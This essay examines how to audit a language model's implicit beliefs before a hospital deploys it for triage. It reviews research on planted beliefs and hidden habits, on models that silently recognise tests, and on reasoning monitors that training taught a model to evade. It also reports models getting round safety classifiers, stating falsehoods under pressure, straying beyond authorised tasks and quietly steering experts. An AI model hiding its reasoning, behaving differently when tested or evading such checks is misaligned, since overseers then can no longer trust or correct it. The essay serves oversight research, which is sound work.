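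Adding unrelated text to the training removed most of these traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted belief. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) found this remedy unreliable. It compared models that expressed a planted habit about equally often but had acquired it in different ways. The habits included recommending Italian food and mentioning submarines in military contexts. Eight of the comparisons used an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations. Adding unrelated text made the habit harder to find in two of them, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

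The most realistic method of planting a habit altered part of the model's original training data, so the model learned the habit along with everything else at that stage. The oracle led to the right answer for only 10.8% of these models on average, compared with 41.1% for trained models overall. The rate was also low, at 16.3%, for models that had learned a habit by imitating another model's answers. All the models tested were small, with about a billion parameters, and the habits were harmless, so the exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model that screens patients.

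The difference would greatly change an estimate of what an audit has missed. Suppose an auditor finds four unplanted beliefs in a model. If the method finds 41.1% of such beliefs, we would expect the model to have about 10 in total, but if it finds 10.8%, we would expect about 37. The auditor can't determine from the audit alone which rate to use.

Planted beliefs are not always easier to find, so an unrealistic test can make a method look worse as well as better. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that careless training can damage a model in ways that hide the belief. One damaged model answered only "yes" or "no" when asked to explain its decision. When they reanalysed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the habits were easier to read from the activations of models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

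Wang and colleagues also ran the test closest to the high-stakes uses audits are meant for. They planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B: toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for the young, and prescribing low doses to Asian patients. The training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the way the model explained its answers came from its earlier training. An AI auditor then questioned 163 biased models. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. When it had no access to a model's internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the patient trait behind its answer.

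That result shows where reading a model's reasoning will fail. A hospital would most want an audit to catch biases that affect the answer but rarely appear in the explanation. Internal tools didn't reliably help the auditor. They all helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the auditor do worse on age.

Wang and colleagues also began by showing the auditor ten cases in which the model had given the biased answer, an advantage a real auditor would lack. This tests whether an auditor can explain a known pattern of errors. A hospital's auditor would first have to find such cases among thousands of ordinary ones, without knowing whether to sort them by age, race, postcode or a factor nobody had considered.

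Beliefs from ordinary training may also have no clear boundaries. A medical model could associate women with rheumatoid arthritis because many patients with the disease in its training text were women, even if no document said doctors should favour the diagnosis. The same text could affect what the model associates with pain, age and returning for treatment. We could count this as one belief about women or as twenty about different symptoms, and the proportion of beliefs an audit found would depend on how we counted. Planting beliefs avoids this problem because the experimenter decides in advance what counts as one belief.

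Experimenters can only plant beliefs they have thought of, and auditors may think to look for the same ones. A high detection rate on such beliefs is little evidence that auditors would find an assumption neither group had thought of. Having separate groups choose the planted beliefs would help, especially if some of them, such as nurses or loan officers, knew the intended use well.

AuditBench mostly planted habits and loyalties, and Slocum and colleagues planted facts that are either true or false. None of these studies planted a prior, such as a 60% chance that a man will live to 80, so they can't show whether chains of estimates recover one. Plunkett and colleagues came closer, because each of their fictional flat buyers had numerical priorities. To test priors in a similar way, researchers could train a model on records from an invented population with an unusual spread of lifespans,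 without stating the spread. The auditor would then run the chains, ask the model directly, and compare both results with the records. Because the model could have learned the spread wrongly, the researchers would need to check its predictions for new members of that population before using the records to judge either method.

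## Elicitation as an audit before deployment

Measuring a model's belief, such as that a patient has a 4% chance of a heart attack, is not enough for a hospital to decide whether to use the model. The hospital also has to determine what the model will do there, which of its beliefs could cause harm in that role, how much error to accept, and what to do if the error is larger.

The audit starts with the model's role because the same belief can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An assistant that assumes every patient can reach a hospital in half an hour may work well in a city but not on an island. Starting with the role also keeps the list of beliefs manageable, because auditors can skip irrelevant ones, such as a triage assistant's beliefs about ancient history.

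The hospital should set its limits before it sees any results. Suppose a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks by chance. The probability that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so most such audits of sound models will find a failure. Unless the hospital has already decided which failures are serious, it can dismiss them all if it wants the model, or treat any one as decisive if it doesn't. It should also decide in advance what will follow from a serious failure. The consequences can be milder than rejection, but there is little point in an audit if no result would change what the hospital does.

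### A design for a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital runs a night-time message service for adults. An assistant built on a language model reads each message and recommends either the emergency department or a next-day appointment. A nurse sees the recommendation and sends the reply. The hospital considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, so the assistant should recommend the emergency department whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

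The limits below are only illustrations, and a real hospital would have to choose its own.

| Question | Method | Limit | If the assistant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are its probabilities accurate? | Ask for a number in a new conversation and compare it with what happened to past patients | At most 1% of patients rated below 9% had an emergency | Do not deploy |
| Does it apply the hospital's costs? | Fit its threshold from many recommendations | Threshold between 6% and 12% | Let ordinary software apply the threshold to the stated probability |
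| What does it assume when a message leaves something out? | Leave the fact out, then state it each way | Adding the fact moves the recommendation by at most 10 points | Ask every patient for the fact |
| Do sex or postcode change the advice for the same symptoms? | Swap one detail, with exact repeats and paraphrases as controls | At most 3 points beyond the controls, unless doctors approve the reason | Restrict the use or reject the model |
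| Do separate runs agree? | Send each message 25 times in new conversations | At least 90% agreement | Let the nurse decide without a recommendation |
| What is missing from this list? | Open-ended search by people who did not write it | No serious new finding | Extend the list and test again |

The first check uses the stated probability because, for strong models, a single report captures most of what drives the decisions. To catch a consistent distortion, the hospital also compares the reports with outcomes and states explicitly how bad each kind of error would be. The design leaves out chains of estimates because the auditor would have to supply the likelihood, which here is the chance that someone having a heart attack would write this particular message. It also leaves out probes because the hospital has no access to the model's activations.

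In the third check, a 68-year-old woman writes that she has felt dizzy since starting new tablets, and does not mention whether anyone is with her. The auditor sends the message 100 times as written, 100 times with "my husband is here" and 100 times with "I live alone". Suppose the assistant recommends the emergency department in 22, 20 and 61 of these runs, respectively. The first two rates are close, so the assistant apparently assumes that someone is there to help when the message doesn't say. Adding that the patient lives alone raises the rate by 39 percentage points, far beyond the limit of 10. The hospital can add a question about living alone to its form instead of rejecting the assistant. It then has to repeat the other checks with new cases, because the extra answer changes every prompt.

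The fifth check affects staffing. If the runs disagree on 8% of messages and the service gets 400 a night, 32 go to the nurse without a recommendation. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers on models such as Jev, recommends that any system that passes doubtful cases to people report its calibration on cases not used to tune it and an explicit budget for human review. A nurse who has time for only 20 of the 32 messages will rush or skip the other 12, which the audit should count as unreviewed.

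### Three hundred clean cases

Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 300 past patients whom it rated below 9%, and none had an emergency. If the true rate of missed emergencies is r and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no emergencies is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is 0.99%, so the test rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The assistant just meets the limit in the table. But if 100,000 patients a year get the same advice, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 missed emergencies.

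The bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of cases. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 clean cases.

The bound also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are 15 patient stories with 20 small variations each, and the assistant handles every version of a story alike, the hospital has effectively run 15 tests. No failures in 15 tests is compatible with a failure rate of 18%. The bound is also of little use for small groups. If 1% of patients are recent immigrants who describe chest pain in unfamiliar terms, about three of the 300 cases will come from them, and three results without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 63% in that group.

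Testing every kind of patient separately is not feasible. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the patient is pregnant, diabetic or living alone, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 profiles. If a harmful assumption affects only one of them, 300 profiles chosen at random will miss it about 75% of the time. Assumptions that depend on only two attributes take far fewer tests to check, because six well-chosen profiles include all four combinations of any two of the ten attributes. But some combinations appear only once in those six profiles, so the test will reveal only a large and consistent effect, and it can miss one that needs three attributes together.

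### Beliefs that nobody put on the list

All of this assumes that the auditor knows which attributes to vary. A list of propositions can't include the ones its writers never thought of, and they can't find these gaps by rereading it. A computer can't list every possibility for the auditor to choose from, either. A model could treat any group of the 1,024 profiles as special, and the number of possible groups, 2¹⁰²⁴, has 309 digits. Even a full list would cover only the ten attributes that somebody chose.

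An auditor can estimate how many relevant assumptions have been missed by having two groups list them separately and comparing the lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many turn up in a second. If doctors name 40 assumptions that could matter, nurses name 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two groups have named 50 between them, so about ten are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because doctors and nurses share much of their training and tend to think of the same things. The method also can't count assumptions that neither group could ever think of.

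Some checks can detect a problem without identifying it. If the assistant's stated probabilities are not decision-sufficient, the auditor can compare patients who got the same probability but different recommendations to find out what else influenced the decisions. Comparing the assistant's errors with outcomes can work the same way. Both methods need outcome data, and an assumption that does harm only in rare cases will take a long time to show up in the data. An open-ended search also helps, but even the better methods in AuditBench missed over 40% of planted behaviours.

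### A different prompt, memory or version

An audit result applies to the system that produced it, including its instructions, its tools and anything it remembers about the user. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) found that published test results can describe a different system from the one available to customers. They audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers on its devices. Apple's published results are for versions with a component, trained for particular tasks, that outside developers can't use.

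Pandey and colleagues asked the public version 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist. It gave a confident answer to 69% of them, compared with 7% to 26% for three other small models. On ordinary factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have sent almost none. A developer could not have learned this from the published results. The researchers did not test Apple's private versions, so they can't say whether reliability is worse without the private component.

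They also found a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. When software asked the same question several times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed, confident answers to false premises fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions still answered rose from 43% to 83%. The triage assistant could use this safeguard, at several times the running cost. It would not help with an assumption the model makes in every run, such as the one about the dizzy woman's husband.

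Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's conclusions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three AI agents analysed identical samples of data to decide whether a signal could be used to time the market. Claude Opus answered yes for 32% of samples when the prompt's last sentence called this very unlikely, and for 61% when the last sentence said that earlier research had found a genuine signal. The other two agents' rates rose from 19% to 59% and from 34% to 87%. The optimistic sentence led to more positive conclusions even for samples in which the signal was worthless.

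A Bayesian would also take earlier research into account, so the shift is not in itself a fault. But it is a problem for an audit, because such sentences are easy to add later. If a manager adds "most people who write at night are not seriously ill" to the assistant's instructions after the audit, that may change the prior the audit measured.

Memory has a similar effect and varies from user to user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested agents whose stored notes named a publisher the user preferred. The notes raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. This was roughly what the user wanted, but an auditor who tested the agents with an empty memory would not have seen the change. An assistant that remembers a patient's earlier false alarms might discount her next message, so the hospital should either switch memory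 off or include realistic histories in the test.

Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A ten-week audit of Fable 5.1 that began on 1 September would have finished after Fable 5.2 was released. How far findings carry over from one version to the next is often unknown. Tang and Zheng point out that every study of Jev in their review covered essentially the same version, within days of its release.

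A hospital can reduce this risk by having its supplier keep the version fixed and by rerunning a standard set of cases before accepting an update. It also needs to know how many answers change when the same version is run again. In one study that Tang and Zheng cite, 4 of 510 Jev labels changed when the researchers repeated an identical run. If 40 of 510 recommendations changed after an update, chance probably wouldn't explain the difference, and the hospital would need to repeat the full audit.

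### A model that recognises the test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often stated in its reasoning that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to match what it would do in real situations.

Counting such statements is the usual way to measure the problem, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so an auditor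 who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether this silent recognition can be detected in a model's activations. They needed to know when it occurred, so they built a model that signals it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents about fictional models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes, 22 measurements from a tool that translates activations into words, and activation oracles. All of these came from the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

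Without special instructions, the model added a sign to 91% of its answers on a multiple-choice knowledge exam but to only 8% of its answers to real users' messages. A request for a probability between 0 and 1, or a bet that wins four points, looks more like the exam than like a patient's message. The questions that reveal beliefs most precisely may therefore be the ones a model most easily recognises as tests.

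However, the sign is an imperfect indicator. On a set of harmful requests, the original model remarked in 14% of cases that it was probably being evaluated, but the trained model never added the sign. It evidently learned to mark exam-like questions more than other kinds of test.

The study did not test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the research that Donnelly and colleagues cite on this is mixed. In some experiments, altering a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Recognition alone therefore doesn't invalidate an audit, but the hospital should check for an effect. It could let the assistant process live messages for a few weeks without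 showing anyone its recommendations. If the assistant recommends the emergency department for 18% of patients in the test but 11% of similar patients in the live service, the test has failed to predict its behaviour, whatever the reason.

### Training against the audit

An audit can also lose its value when developers train on its results. Suppose the assistant sometimes writes that a patient is probably exaggerating, and the developer penalises this each time. The assistant can avoid the penalty equally well by dropping the assumption or by no longer mentioning it.

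Google described a case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

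Training could also make a model's stated probabilities agree with one another and with its decisions without making them accurate. An auditor should therefore keep some questions, and preferably an entire method, secret so that the developer can't train on them. Auditors would also benefit from knowing how well a model can control what it reveals. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

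### Could the nurse catch the errors instead?

Having the nurse read every message and make the final decision may not let the hospital skip much of the audit. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, suggests why. In the trial, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with an AI agent's help. They had to recommend whether to expand or end an advice programme for farmers.

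Four decisions along the way had two reasonable options each. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, participants chose between:

- crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost
- two ways of comparing farms
- all member farms and only those enrolled in the programme
- counting every farm equally and weighting farms by production.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants didn't know that its preference was random.

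Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That rate would result if 72% of choices followed the agent and the other 28% were independent of it, with half of those matching by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

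Participants also did not reliably report this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A hospital would therefore learn little by asking its nurses how often they relied on the assistant.

A nurse who concentrated on the final recommendation might miss the agent's influence at earlier steps. The agent's random preference about the recommendation had an estimated effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But its preferences as a whole predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that much of the influence came through the earlier choices. In triage, the agent might write a summary that mentions the new tablets but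 leaves out that the patient nearly fainted.

Both options in the trial were always defensible, so it doesn't show that experts accept an agent's mistakes. Accepting a colleague's reasonable suggestion can be sensible, and the participants may have cared little about some of the choices. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That delay is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points. The finding applies directly to implicit beliefs, which matter most when the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer.

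IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The suggested remedies therefore keep the agent but change how people use it, such as having it give the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. The hospital could have nurses record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. Many participants abandoned a position they had already taken, so this may protect patients less than hoped, but it would let the hospital measure how often the assistant changes a nurse's mind and whether the change is for the better.

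Skill may not protect reviewers either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six people is a small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that senior staff will catch what the software misses. Reviewers may also find few signs of error in the answers themselves. Pandey and colleagues compared confident right and wrong answers on 15 features visible to a user, such as length, hedging and readability, and a classifier using all of them did barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.55). A nurse has medical knowledge that the classifier lacked, but she can't rely on these features to spot a wrong answer.

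Reviewers also become less attentive over time. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to step back as their confidence in an agent grew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent that carries out long tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible each action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A hospital could, for example, have a nurse independently assess everyone with chest pain whom the assistant would tell to wait. But the hospital would need the kind of evidence an audit provides before deciding that the assistant is reliable enough for looser review.

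Replacing the nurse with a second AI model creates a similar problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave AI judges a note, attributed to an expert, that contradicted the verdict they had reached without it. The note turned 40% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts into wrong ones on one set of tasks and 48% on another. Weaker notes overturned 4% to 15% of correct verdicts, depending on the set of tasks. A second model should therefore assess the patient before it sees the first model's recommendation.

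Even an attentive and independent nurse sees only one version of each patient's case. She can notice that the model's recommendation is unsafe, but not that it would have been different for a patient with the same symptoms and another postcode. Detecting that requires sending the model both versions, as an audit does. A hospital needs both the audit and the nurse's review because they catch different errors.

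### What laboratories test

Laboratories already test their models extensively before release. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent behaviour, honesty, bias and medical questions. Some of these tests are close to elicitation. The card includes an analysis of the model's internals and BBQ, a benchmark of ambiguous questions about social groups. It also includes MASK, which checks whether a model's statements under pressure differ from what it says under neutral questioning. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low.

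MASK compares a model's statements with its elicited beliefs on particular facts. It doesn't show what the model assumes about a patient who leaves something out, and none of the card's headings covers such assumptions. The omission is understandable, because a laboratory that sells a general model doesn't know whether a customer will use it for triage, loans or poetry. The company that builds the triage assistant, or the hospital that buys it, is better placed to list the beliefs that matter.

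OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The reported problems were greater deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The decision concerned the model's conduct rather than its beliefs, but it shows that a laboratory can let a test result stop a release, as it would sometimes have to do if an audit found a dangerous belief.

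The best evidence for any such test would come from comparing its predictions with what the model did in use. Anthropic's system card provides some of the data for such a comparison. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. At that rate, an audit of 300 random cases would have at most a 3% chance of including one. But the observed rate can test an audit's accuracy only if someone recorded a predicted rate before the monitoring began. The hospital can run this test by recording how often it expects the assistant to send patients in each main group to the emergency department, then comparing those predictions with the actual rates after three months.

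Outsiders mostly have to work from what AI companies publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on transparency and on how far readers can verify them. It does not evaluate the models directly.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the audit described here. As adopted in 2024, it classifies systems for emergency patient triage and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Before release, providers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance to suit the intended purpose. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

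The Act mentions assumptions too, but these are the developer's assumptions about what its data measure and represent. It also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Neither duty requires examining what a finished model believes, although a provider could reasonably use elicitation to show that it had managed the risks. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

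The American measures target the companies that develop the most advanced models. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

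Neither measure, as reported, requires anyone to examine a model's beliefs, and an audit of a developer would not cover a particular hospital's instructions, forms and patients. Until a rule requires such an examination, the hospital can require it in its contract with the supplier. The supplier would have to keep the model version fixed, announce updates in time for a new test, and allow enough queries to repeat the audit on the system that patients will use.
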